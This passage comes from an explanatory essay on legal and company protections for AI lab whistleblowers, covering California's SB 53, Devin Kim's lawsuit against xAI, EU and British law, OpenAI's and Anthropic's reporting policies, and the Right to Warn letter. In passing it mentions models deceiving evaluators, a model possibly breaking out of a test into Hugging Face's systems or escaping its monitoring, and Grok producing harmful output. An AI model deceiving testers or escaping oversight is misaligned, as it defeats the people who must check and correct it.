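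A lab may not make or enforce any policy or contract, including a secrecy agreement, that prevents these reports. But the law protects reports to only a few recipients. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* points out that it isn't clear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority", or whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The doubt about Congress is real, but "Attorney General" probably means California's. SB 53 also requires the Attorney General to publish annual summaries of employee reports and send them to the Legislature, and California is unlikely to be able to require that of a federal official.

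The researcher who posted sentence (c), the test result, could have sent it to the attorney general instead. The failures happened during tests, and SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident excludes deception in an evaluation designed to bring it out, but she may report a danger before any incident has happened. Besides giving the failure rate, she would need to explain how the failures could plausibly lead to harm on the scale the Act requires.

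The National Law Review notes that covered employees can sue over retaliation under SB 53, but private individuals cannot sue over the law's other duties. Before the trial, a court can order a lab not to retaliate, and it must consider whether the lab's conduct would frighten other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal. An employee's report is exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general may pass it to other parts of government, and the public may learn of it only through an anonymised annual summary, due to start in 2027.

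### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company and its owner SpaceX in a California court on June 9, 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he now heads an AI safety think tank. The events described below are his allegations.

According to Kim's complaint against xAI, he joined in April 2024, when the company had about 30 employees. From December 2024 he complained that it gave safety too few people and too little attention. He told Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, and his own supervisor, the cofounder Jimmy Ba, that the company's chatbot, Grok, might give people usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons. In July 2025, he proposed stronger tests for biological risks and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. When Kim and others raised warnings, Ba responded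 that "AI safety is useless".

Kim and Hendrycks were also studying whether Grok treated racial groups differently. That July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on X, and Kim moved to the safety team full time. In August he sent the legal department a written report on discrimination by the model. He presented his findings to the head of legal and later to Musk, and he gave Musk an update on Friday, September 12. The following Monday, Ba told Kim that the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him. A demonstration had been planned for that week. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting. Hendrycks said there was no basis for the dismissal, and later told Kim that Ba had repeatedly changed his reason for it.

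Kim brings five claims. Two are for retaliation, one under section 1102.5 and one under section 98.6, which protects people who exercise their Labor Code rights. The others are for wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy, unfair competition and bad faith. In the bad faith claim, he says xAI dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting. He wants compensation for lost pay and distress, punitive damages and legal costs.

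He made all the reports in the complaint inside the company, which would have defeated a Dodd-Frank claim but not one under section 1102.5. The timing also helps him, because section 98.6 creates a presumption of retaliation, which the employer can rebut, when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of protected activity. His August report falls well within that period.

He will have a harder time showing that he reasonably suspected lawbreaking. On weapons, he cites a federal law against giving someone instructions while knowing they intend to use them for violence. xAI could answer that it doesn't know what any particular user intends. On bias, he cites a California provision that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI, which reads more like a principle than a rule a company can break. He also cites consumer protection law, arguing that xAI misrepresented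 Grok as safe and unbiased. That seems a better fit, but the complaint doesn't describe him telling anyone at xAI that the company was misleading customers.

Kim's most specific allegation of lawbreaking in the complaint is that Ba misrepresented a coding model in August 2025 to avoid tests required by EU rules. He says Musk had to intervene. But Kim doesn't say he reported this, so it may do little to support a claim that xAI punished him for his reports.

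Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) notes that the suit came months after a global uproar over people using Grok to digitally undress others. Kim presents that episode as proof that he was right about the company. It makes his concerns look more reasonable, but it isn't evidence of why Ba dismissed him.

Kim doesn't invoke SB 53, which became law two weeks after he lost his job. The Act would have helped him only in part. He was probably a covered employee once he joined the safety team, and a warning that Grok could help someone make a biological weapon is close to the Act's first type of catastrophe. The Act would not have covered his findings on racial bias. No answer from xAI has been publicly reported, and there has been no ruling on his claims.

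### Politics and working conditions

Sentence (e), "Lawmakers should pass the AI safety bill now in front of them", has the best legal protection of anything in the Saturday post. Section 1101 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to have any rule or policy that prevents employees from taking part in politics or controls their political activities. Section 1102 forbids employers to use the threat of dismissal to make employees follow or abandon a line of political action.

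The state's Supreme Court read these sections broadly in *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone & Telegraph* (1979). The plaintiffs said that the telephone company discriminated against openly gay people and those who campaigned for gay rights. The court held that political activity extends beyond parties and elections to supporting a cause and acting to persuade others to accept it, and that the campaign for gay rights qualified. A public appeal to pass a bill is a more ordinary example of political activity.

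The protection also covers comments that embarrass an employer. In *Ali v. L.A. Focus Publication* (2003), a newspaper editor said he had lost his job for criticising a congresswoman on a radio programme in his own time. An appeals court let his claim go ahead and rejected the idea that an employer could dismiss him for his outside political views.

A lab therefore couldn't lawfully dismiss the researcher for sentence (e). It could argue that it had no "rule, regulation, or policy" on politics and had only made a decision about one person, but section 1102 also covers threats of dismissal. Her bigger problem would still be the test result in (c), which the lab could give as its reason for dismissing her.

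She might argue that sentences (a) and (b) are protected too, because she uses the risk of catastrophe and her employer's conduct as reasons to pass the bill. The broad definition in *Gay Law Students* gives her a decent argument, since people who campaign for safety laws have to be able to explain why they want them. But a judge might well treat the parts of the post separately, because otherwise an employee could protect any grievance by adding a sentence about a bill. She would have a better chance if she had written one connected argument for the bill and left out the test result.

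New York law protects her much less. Section 201-d of its Labor Law defines political activities as running for office, campaigning for a candidate and certain fundraising, so urging lawmakers to pass a bill probably doesn't count.

California's section 232.5 protects employees who disclose their working conditions to anyone. Unlike section 7, it doesn't require employees to act as a group, but it excludes proprietary information and trade secrets. Sentence (b) would need a clearer link to working conditions to qualify.

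### Warnings about lawful activities

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning on X. Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

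Suppose Coxon had posted this and tried to stay at Anthropic. Section 1102.5 wouldn't have helped, because the post accused the companies of irresponsibility, not a crime, and a post on X isn't a report to an agency or a superior. The second reason also rules out SB 53. Section 7 wouldn't have covered the post because Coxon was acting alone and wasn't writing about working conditions. That leaves the law on political activity, but the quoted words don't mention a bill.

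The Saturday post runs into the same gap. The table assumes that its author works in California.

| Sentence | On her blog | In a report to California's attorney general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) One in ten chance of catastrophe | Probably unprotected, unless it is part of a political argument | Unprotected, because it identifies no breach and no specific danger |
| (b) "My employer is being reckless" | Probably unprotected, unless it is about politics or working conditions | Unprotected without facts to support it |
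| (c) The test result | Unprotected | Protected if she reasonably believes it shows a catastrophic danger or a breach of law |
| (d) The new way to measure the danger | Unprotected | Unprotected on its own |
| (e) "Pass the bill" | Protected | Protected |

New York and Illinois protect more warnings about dangers that break no law than California does, but they don't protect warnings made in public. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no employee protections like those in California's SB 53, so researchers there depend on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. It covers employees, former employees and independent contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the activity is legal. They must usually try to tell the employer before going to a public body.

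Sayidali and colleagues say that state laws protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as the only exception. Illinois became another in 2025, when it added similar wording about danger to its general Whistleblower Act. Researchers there can use that Act regardless of what the state's new frontier AI law, SB 315, provides. None of these state provisions has a 50-casualty threshold.

LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), comments to the experts advising California before it passed SB 53, recommended that the experts refer to this common kind of wording. California adopted such wording, "specific and substantial danger", but tied it to catastrophic risk, which made the protection far narrower.

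The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give nationwide protection to reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. It would cover reports inside the company and to the government, and stop employers from forcing retaliation claims into arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom leads AIWI, say courts haven't interpreted "substantial and specific" danger as requiring a catastrophe. They think it is unclear whether current law would protect an employee who had told a government body beforehand that an OpenAI model might break out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems.

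Congress has not passed the Act. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections that would also cover contractors. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. Those votes don't mean that either chamber has accepted the amendment. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

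Congress could also weaken California's protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 gives way to conflicting federal law, so a broad override could put its employee protections at risk. Section 1102.5 should be safer because it isn't about AI.

Even if Grassley's bill passes, it will protect people who warn the authorities or their own company, and Coxon was warning the public.

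### Going public in Europe and Britain

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects some disclosures to the public. It covers contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Since August 2, 2026, it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The directive therefore comes closer than most American laws to covering warnings about danger. Someone at a lab's Paris office who thinks the lab is ignoring such a risk can report it as a suspected breach of law.

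An employee normally has to report a breach to a public authority first, whether or not she also tells the company, and may go public if nobody takes appropriate action in time. The authority generally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. She can go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. She can also do this if reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance if someone might destroy the evidence.

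If she meets these conditions, a contract can't remove the protection, and her employer has to prove that it dismissed her for some other reason. She could disclose a test result like the one in sentence (c) if doing so was necessary to reveal the breach. Posting it on a Saturday, a few days after the test and without telling any authority, would be much harder to justify unless the danger was urgent.

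Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended by the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, lets a worker disclose information that she reasonably believes tends to show danger to someone's health or safety, even if no law has been broken. She must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. A contract can't prevent a protected disclosure. If her employer dismisses her for making one, she can claim compensation with no upper limit, however short her time in the job.

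The rules are stricter when she goes to the press or the public. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must have acted reasonably in the circumstances. Usually she must also have already raised the matter with her employer or an official body, or have good reason to fear that she will face retaliation or that evidence will be concealed. The Act drops that last requirement if the problem is "exceptionally serious". A researcher at Google DeepMind in London might well argue that a model escaping its monitoring meets that standard.

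She would still have to disclose information, not just an opinion. In *Kilraine v. Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that an allegation can count as information if it contains enough specific facts. The test result in (c) would qualify, but "My employer is being reckless" would not.

The estimate in sentence (a) has another problem. The Act covers danger that has happened, is happening or is "likely" to happen, and in *Kraus v. Penna* (2004) an appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. That case was about breaches of legal duties. If a tribunal applied the same meaning to danger, a worker's estimate of a one in ten chance of catastrophe would be too low to count as "likely".

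## Company promises not to punish staff who raise concerns

A lab can promise its staff more protection than the law gives them. OpenAI was the first frontier lab to publish such a promise, in October 2024, five months after its exit documents became public. Anthropic published a narrower one in December 2025. Both policies explain how to report a problem and promise not to punish anyone who does so in good faith.

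### OpenAI's two versions

OpenAI's first policy was three pages long. The revision of January 12, 2026 has 13 pages, including rules for particular countries.

| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety concerns | Breaches of law or company policy | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society |
| Good faith | Not defined | A reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention |
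| Reports to outside authorities | Not prohibited | Allowed without telling OpenAI first, and protected from retaliation |
| Response times | None | Acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days, for misconduct reports |
| Objections to a lawful launch | Referred to the team responsible | Reviewed by the Compliance team |

The biggest change in OpenAI's 2026 policy is the new category of "AI Safety Concerns." Under the 2024 policy, if a researcher thought a lawful product launch was dangerous, her concern counted only as a complaint about a business decision, which OpenAI referred to the teams responsible for the subject. She could end up complaining to the people whose decision worried her. The 2026 policy provides a separate route for safety concerns, and its examples include gaps in the launch process and risks from new capabilities.

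The good-faith test is fairly easy to meet. The researcher doesn't have to be right about the danger, as long as she reasonably believes someone should look into it further. OpenAI excludes concerns that a person knows are false or misleading.

OpenAI's promise covers reports to outside authorities, including regulators, the police, Congress and California's attorney general. SB 53 may not protect a report to a member of Congress, so OpenAI may have promised more here than the law requires.

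OpenAI sets deadlines for responding to reports in its misconduct procedure, but not in its separate procedure for safety concerns. Someone who reports a dangerous model is told only that Compliance will let her know when its review has ended. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring monthly updates on certain anonymous reports.

In a misconduct case at OpenAI, investigators collect documents and interview people to determine whether someone broke a rule. In a safety case, Compliance consults experts and asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It may send the concern to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or a board committee, or leave the decision alone if it concludes that the right people were involved. OpenAI says this process "is not considered a formal investigation".

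This approach is defensible because compliance officers are poorly placed to overrule safety scientists, and experts often disagree in good faith. But a review can end without anyone deciding whether the researcher was right about the danger. If her manager later called her concern baseless, she would have no official finding to rely on.

### Where the promise stops

The main text of OpenAI's policy promises protection for reports inside the company and to authorities. Only the EU appendix discusses public disclosure, and it repeats the limited circumstances in which the EU's whistleblower directive allows it. The appendix has no entry for Britain. OpenAI says it left out countries whose law adds nothing or doesn't apply to it, but British law protects some disclosures to the press and public. An employee in London who relied on the policy could easily miss that protection.

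In a statement published with the revision, OpenAI (2026) distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. Confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The company justified this restriction partly by citing its technology's importance to national security.

The policy protects people who raise concerns, but it also lists several grounds for disciplining them, and these go beyond trade secrets. Its examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties, "including media leaks", and the use of unapproved communication channels. The rule on channels could matter to the researchers dismissed in October 2026, whose Signal chats reportedly drew the company's suspicion.

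### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's assessment

AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy with outside specialists and sent OpenAI its criticisms. OpenAI replied that it was already working on a revision, so it is hard to know how much AIWI influenced the new policy. In a preliminary assessment, AIWI found that the new policy wholly or partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical.

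One of those three improvements was a central role for Compliance. Under the old policy, the legal team was heavily involved in handling reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that this created a conflict of interest, since the same lawyers would have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute. The other two were the separate category for AI safety and the response times. AIWI gave too much credit for the response times, because it didn't mention that they belong to the misconduct procedure.

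It also found several gaps:

- OpenAI doesn't say whether staff could enforce its promise in court, beyond the rights they already have by law.
- Nothing in the policy shows how independent Compliance is from the lawyers, the HR department and senior executives.
- An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no described right of appeal, and no direct route to the board's safety committee.
- Only the EU appendix requires the employee's consent before the company shares her identity more widely.
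- OpenAI doesn't promise to measure how well the system works or to publish figures on its use.

AIWI was also worried about attorney-client privilege, which lets a company keep conversations with its lawyers out of a lawsuit. If lawyers take part in an investigation, an employee who later sues may never see what they said about her report.

SB 53 requires some of what the policy leaves out, such as quarterly reports to directors and an annual notice telling staff about their rights. OpenAI may do these things without mentioning them in the policy. AIWI did praise OpenAI for apparently letting all staff, not only those the Act covers, use the anonymous reporting line for SB 53 concerns.

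### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on the safeguards models need as they become more capable. Lawbreaking and other misconduct fall under separate policies that Anthropic hadn't published, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic wrote the published policy for employees and board members, but research partners and outside evaluators can apparently use it too.

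Anthropic staff can report anonymously, through an outside service called NAVEX, that the company has broken its own safety rules. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when the policy came out, and reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president. Senior executives therefore receive the complaints, though Anthropic also promised internal and external reviews of whether it follows the reporting policy. AIWI said no other frontier lab had publicly committed to monitoring its reporting system in this way.

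Anthropic says the law protects internal reports of RSP breaches from retaliation, but AIWI couldn't tell which law it meant. SB 53 is an obvious candidate, but Anthropic complies with it through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and calls the RSP voluntary. An employee who reports a breach of a rule found only in the RSP may therefore have no statutory protection, unless the breach also creates a catastrophic danger or breaks another law.

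The published policy doesn't cover a researcher who thinks that Anthropic is following the RSP but that the RSP is too weak. She could raise this in the company's general forum for safety concerns. The other two internal channels are an emergency system for harmful uses of Anthropic's services and the anonymous channel for RSP breaches.

### What the other labs have disclosed

The Future of Life Institute surveyed AI companies about their reporting policies twice in 2025. In July, xAI said that its HR department oversaw reports, that investigations needed management's approval and that staff couldn't report anonymously. By November, according to its answers to the second survey, investigations no longer needed approval and staff could report anonymously.

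Other parts of xAI's policy apparently became weaker. In July, xAI said the policy covered credible safety concerns and pressure to lower safety standards, but in November it listed only breaches of law. It also named several forbidden kinds of retaliation in July, including dismissal, but none in November. xAI dismissed Devin Kim in September, after he had raised safety concerns inside the company. In its answers to the two surveys, xAI didn't explain why it changed the policy or say whether the same person gave both sets of answers.

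OpenAI's answers show why it helps to read the policies themselves. The institute asked whether companies protected staff who went to outsiders, such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups, when internal channels failed. OpenAI chose "Full", the strongest answer, but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies, and its later policy lists media leaks as misconduct. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also chose "Full", but outsiders can't check Google DeepMind's answer against a complete policy.

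When asked about agreements that could deter people from disclosing AI risks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said their agreements restricted only public disclosure. OpenAI added it still had mutual nondisparagement agreements in specific cases. Anthropic said it had no such restrictions. It probably understood the question more narrowly than the wording suggests, since its staff can hardly be free to publish internal test results.

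Anthropic is the only one of these labs to have published a dedicated policy since the 2025 surveys. The table shows each lab's position as reported in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 3.

| Company | Published reporting policy | Covers dangers that break no rule? | Quality score out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes, for RSP breaches | Yes by its own account, but not in the published policy | 5.7 |
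| Google DeepMind | No, only Google's general code of conduct | Yes, by its own account | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 5.4 |
| Meta | No, only its code of conduct and a harassment policy | It is developing a procedure for catastrophic risks | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | Not according to its November 2025 answers | 1.0 |

The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. The scores combine published documents with the companies' own survey answers, so Google gets full marks for protecting responsible disclosures to the media even though the public can't read the policy. OpenAI gets zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy describes this. Meta's score is a poor guide to how it treats critics. The Future of Life Institute itself thought Meta undermined its reasonable policy scores by enforcing a nondisparagement agreement.

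Every company scored zero for monitoring whether an employee suffers retaliation in the year after an investigation. OpenAI says it "may" check on people 30 to 45 days after certain misconduct cases close. That is too early to catch a poor annual review or a smaller grant of shares the following spring.

Labs have resisted outside pressure more than their policies might suggest. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did, however, publicly endorse SB 53 in September 2025. When AIWI asked companies to publish their policies, one company, which The Information doesn't name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

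### Whether a researcher could enforce the promise

California courts sometimes treat a company policy as part of the employment contract, though a policy isn't normally a contract. In *Foley v. Interactive Data* (1988), Daniel Foley told his employer that the FBI was investigating his new supervisor for embezzlement at a previous job, and the company later dismissed him. The state's Supreme Court held that he couldn't sue for a violation of public policy, because his report served only the company's private interest. But it let him argue that the company's assurances and written dismissal guidelines amounted to a promise not to dismiss him without good cause.

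In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the California Supreme Court endorsed the view that an implied promise of job security can't override a signed agreement that employment is at will. Most lab employees have probably signed such an agreement, which would make it harder for a researcher to enforce a company's promise not to retaliate. She could answer that the promise is compatible with at-will employment, because the company could still dismiss her for any other reason. This is a decent argument, and OpenAI's published policy contains no statement that it isn't a contract, though her other employment documents may well contain one.

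Even if she won that argument, the company could withdraw the promise for the future. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the court held that a company could end an employment security policy of indefinite length if the policy had been in force for a reasonable time, the company gave reasonable notice and nobody lost benefits they had already earned.

Whether OpenAI's promise is legally binding matters most when a researcher warns about something legal. Section 1102.5 protects her if she reports a crime, regardless of company policy. But the promise may be her only protection if she warns Congress about a lawful launch that she considers reckless but that falls short of SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk.

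### Who decides what counts as retaliation

OpenAI treats retaliation as misconduct, so a complaint about it goes through the misconduct procedure. After checking for conflicts of interest, the company assigns the complaint to a team such as Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others, then reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that investigators can examine senior management and hire outside experts without approval. That gives investigators some independence in finding the facts, but managers still have a say in the outcome.

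OpenAI's definition of retaliation covers dismissal, demotion and subtler treatment, such as deliberately isolating someone, if the company did it because the person raised a concern. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A bad review for "not accepting decisions" could count as either retaliation or feedback, depending on the manager's motive, and the company is the first to judge that motive.

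OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, the month it revised the policy, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation in such a case is itself a message to everyone still at the company. Retaliation is also hard to prove in the October 2026 dismissals, because the three researchers and the company disagree about the reason, as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) presents these dismissals as a reason not to rely on self-policing. Koch leads AIWI and co-wrote the article, so he isn't neutral. But his point about process holds even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, because a company that investigates its own decision can't settle the matter for people who already distrust it.

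Someone outside the company will decide the dispute only if the researcher has a legal claim. Section 1102.5 makes the employer's motive easier to prove, but OpenAI's policy has no similar rule. If she had to rely on the policy as a contract, she would normally need to prove the motive herself, probably before a private arbitrator.

### A researcher who is overruled and then blogs

Suppose a safety researcher at OpenAI in San Francisco thinks the company is about to release a model without adequate monitoring. She tells her manager and the launch team. They disagree, so she takes the concern to Compliance. The launch breaks no law or company rule.

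The policy protects her up to this point because she reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention and has used the channels OpenAI recommends. Compliance consults experts and finds that the right executives knew about her objection when they approved the launch. It then closes the review without deciding whether the monitoring is good enough. The policy describes no appeal, and it states that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

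She then writes on her blog: "I think OpenAI's published safety rules let it release models before anyone can monitor them properly." She uses only public documents and leaves out that she objected and was overruled, because that internal discussion may be confidential.

The post discloses no confidential information, so it doesn't break the policy's ban on doing so. But it probably isn't a protected report. She could cite OpenAI's ban on retaliation against "anyone who raises concerns in good faith", which doesn't specify an audience. OpenAI would answer that the policy asks staff to use the listed channels, separately protects reports to authorities, and mentions the public only in the EU appendix. OpenAI's reading is better, because its detailed rules on outside reports would make little sense if staff could take any concern to any audience.

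If OpenAI dismissed her the following week, it could say the reason was the blog post, not her complaint to Compliance. The policy would still protect the complaint, but she would have to show that it was the real reason for her dismissal. Her case would be stronger if her manager had complained about her report before she published anything, and much weaker if her manager had thanked her for it and promoted her in the meantime.

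If she had sent her objection to a member of Congress instead, OpenAI's promise would have allowed her to include the monitoring results and the fact that her managers had overruled her, and she wouldn't have had to warn the company first. The promise would then have covered both of her reports, though she would still have had to persuade an arbitrator that it was binding.

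## The arguments for company control and for a right to warn

No lab's published policy clearly protects a researcher who warns the public after her managers overrule her, and the law often doesn't either. Some people defend this lack of protection, arguing that a company needs control over what its staff say about danger. Others argue that employers should not be able to forbid or punish certain warnings.

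### The case for control

The argument for company control starts from the fact that a lab pays for the models and tests that teach its researchers about danger, and that its name brings them an audience. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) called Jacob Coxon "a relatively junior researcher" when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Five days later his first post had 169 million views, according to the blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). A mathematician who had never worked at a lab would have reached far fewer people with the same words.

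But researchers bring expertise of their own, and the lab gets their work in return. Paying for someone's training doesn't normally give an employer ownership of their conclusions, so this premise supports requiring secrecy and a disclaimer better than it supports banning opinions. A defender of control could point out that readers remember "Anthropic researcher" and forget "views my own", but readers also remember where former staff worked, and the lab can no longer fire them.

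Defenders also argue that colleagues speak candidly only if they trust each other. Members of a safety team have to admit when they designed a test badly or when a result frightened them, and they may stop if they expect to read about it online. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately. An executive who read that might confide less in the next junior researcher. But the public has a good claim to know when the people building a technology think it is more dangerous than they admit. Coxon also did not name any of them, which limits the damage to trust.

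Aviation offers some evidence on how to protect candour. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots report mistakes, including their own. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. This protects the person who reports a danger without keeping the danger secret. A lab could protect its staff's candour in much the same way, without forbidding them to talk about risk.

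The argument is strongest for dangerous details. Suppose 1,000 employees know a fact that would help someone make a biological weapon, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse, and it is a good reason not to let each employee decide alone.

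This is a much weaker reason to control sentence (b) of the Saturday post, "My employer is being reckless", because that sentence doesn't help anyone build anything. A company veto also creates the opposite problem, since one mistaken or self-interested manager can suppress a warning that the other 999 people think the public should hear.

Finally, defenders point out that nobody has to accept these limits for ever, since a dissenter can resign and then speak. If that is a real option, their case depends less on the other premises.

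### The case for independence

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on June 4, 2024, is the fullest short statement of the opposing argument. It begins with the claim that AI companies have a great deal of private information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society.

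That description was more accurate in 2024 than it is now. California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and labs sometimes give outside evaluators access. Insiders may also know less than their audience assumes. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, though he worried that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

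Coxon did know how his colleagues talked. He told ABC News, in *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), that people throughout the company discussed the technology's big risks around a couple of times a week, and more often in recent months. No law requires a lab to publish how its staff talk about risk, and an outside evaluator wouldn't learn it by testing a model.

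The next premise is that contracts and fear keep insiders quiet. Five of the letter's 13 signatories worked at a lab at the time. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name, but the four OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Staff seem freer to speak now, at least at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence. His freedom is weak evidence about other labs, though, because Anthropic's own leaders say similar things.

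The signatories also objected that the people who run internal channels answer to the company. A company can reply that only it has both enough information to judge a concern and the power to fix the problem the same day. This is a good answer when an employee has found a mistake that management would want to correct, but a poor one when she objects to a decision management made knowingly, because the people who receive her complaint work for the people who made that decision.

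The signatories concluded from this that some speech, including some speech to the public, must be beyond the company's control. But even if their premises are true, they may show only that someone outside the company should hear the warning, such as a regulator who keeps it confidential. The signatories partly conceded this by basing their case on the absence of "effective government oversight", so their argument for publishing confidential facts gets weaker as oversight improves.

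Their argument for publishing opinions doesn't weaken in the same way. Regulators enforce existing rules, so an official who receives a letter saying that the whole industry is moving too fast usually can't act on it. People who want new rules have to persuade voters and lawmakers. The case for public speech is therefore considerably stronger for sentence (b) than for the test result in sentence (c).

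### The four principles

The other named signatories were Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind. Two more former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the field's best-known scientists, endorsed the letter. It asks AI companies to make four commitments, and Saunders later explained which information each one covers.

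| | What the company would promise | Information covered | An example from Saunders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Not to make or enforce agreements against "disparagement" or criticism over risk-related concerns, and not to retaliate for risk-related criticism by hindering any vested economic benefit | Public information, and opinions that reveal nothing confidential | Breach: OpenAI's 2024 exit papers |
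| 2 | To facilitate a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take risk-related concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise | Confidential information related to the concern | Breach: a hotline to one director, who can identify the caller |
| 3 | To support a culture of open criticism, and let current and former staff raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with the public or any of those bodies, if trade secrets and other intellectual property stay appropriately protected | Confidential information related to the concern, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | Breach: quietly reprimanding staff who post anything negative |
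| 4 | Not to retaliate against current and former staff who publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed | All confidential information related to the concern | Proper use: after 30 days without the promised reply, an employee tells a reporter as little as she can |

Under the fourth commitment, the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it first. Until then, staff should keep their freedom to go to the public.

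Saunders defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing or could cause harm. The letter therefore doesn't protect an employee who uses a post about safety to complain about her manager, which is one of his examples of abuse.

The third and fourth commitments are hard to reconcile. The failure rate in sentence (c) is confidential but probably not a trade secret. On Saunders's reading of the third commitment, the researcher could publish it on Saturday. Under the fourth, she would have to try the anonymous process first if her lab had an adequate one. The letter also doesn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. The company will tend to think its process works, while an employee who dislikes the outcome will tend to think it has failed. Saunders acknowledged that the commitments were principles, not laws, and would need more detail. A fixed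 deadline like the one in his example would settle some cases, but not those where the company replies on time and disagrees.

His most useful idea is that the independent organisation could announce that several people had brought it confidential concerns and that it thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on some issue, without revealing the details. Readers would learn more from this than from an employee who calls her lab reckless, because someone without a stake in the dispute would have examined the evidence. Both sides would need to trust the organisation, and a company that paid for it or chose it would have a reason to prefer a lenient one.

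### Critics of the letter

In *The Open Letter*, Kristian Hammond, who directs a centre on the safety of machine intelligence at Northwestern University, said he had expected the signatories to describe the dangers of AI but found them "worried about a piece of paper they signed". He thought they should take a stand immediately and accept the consequences, since clever people can always write books or find other work.

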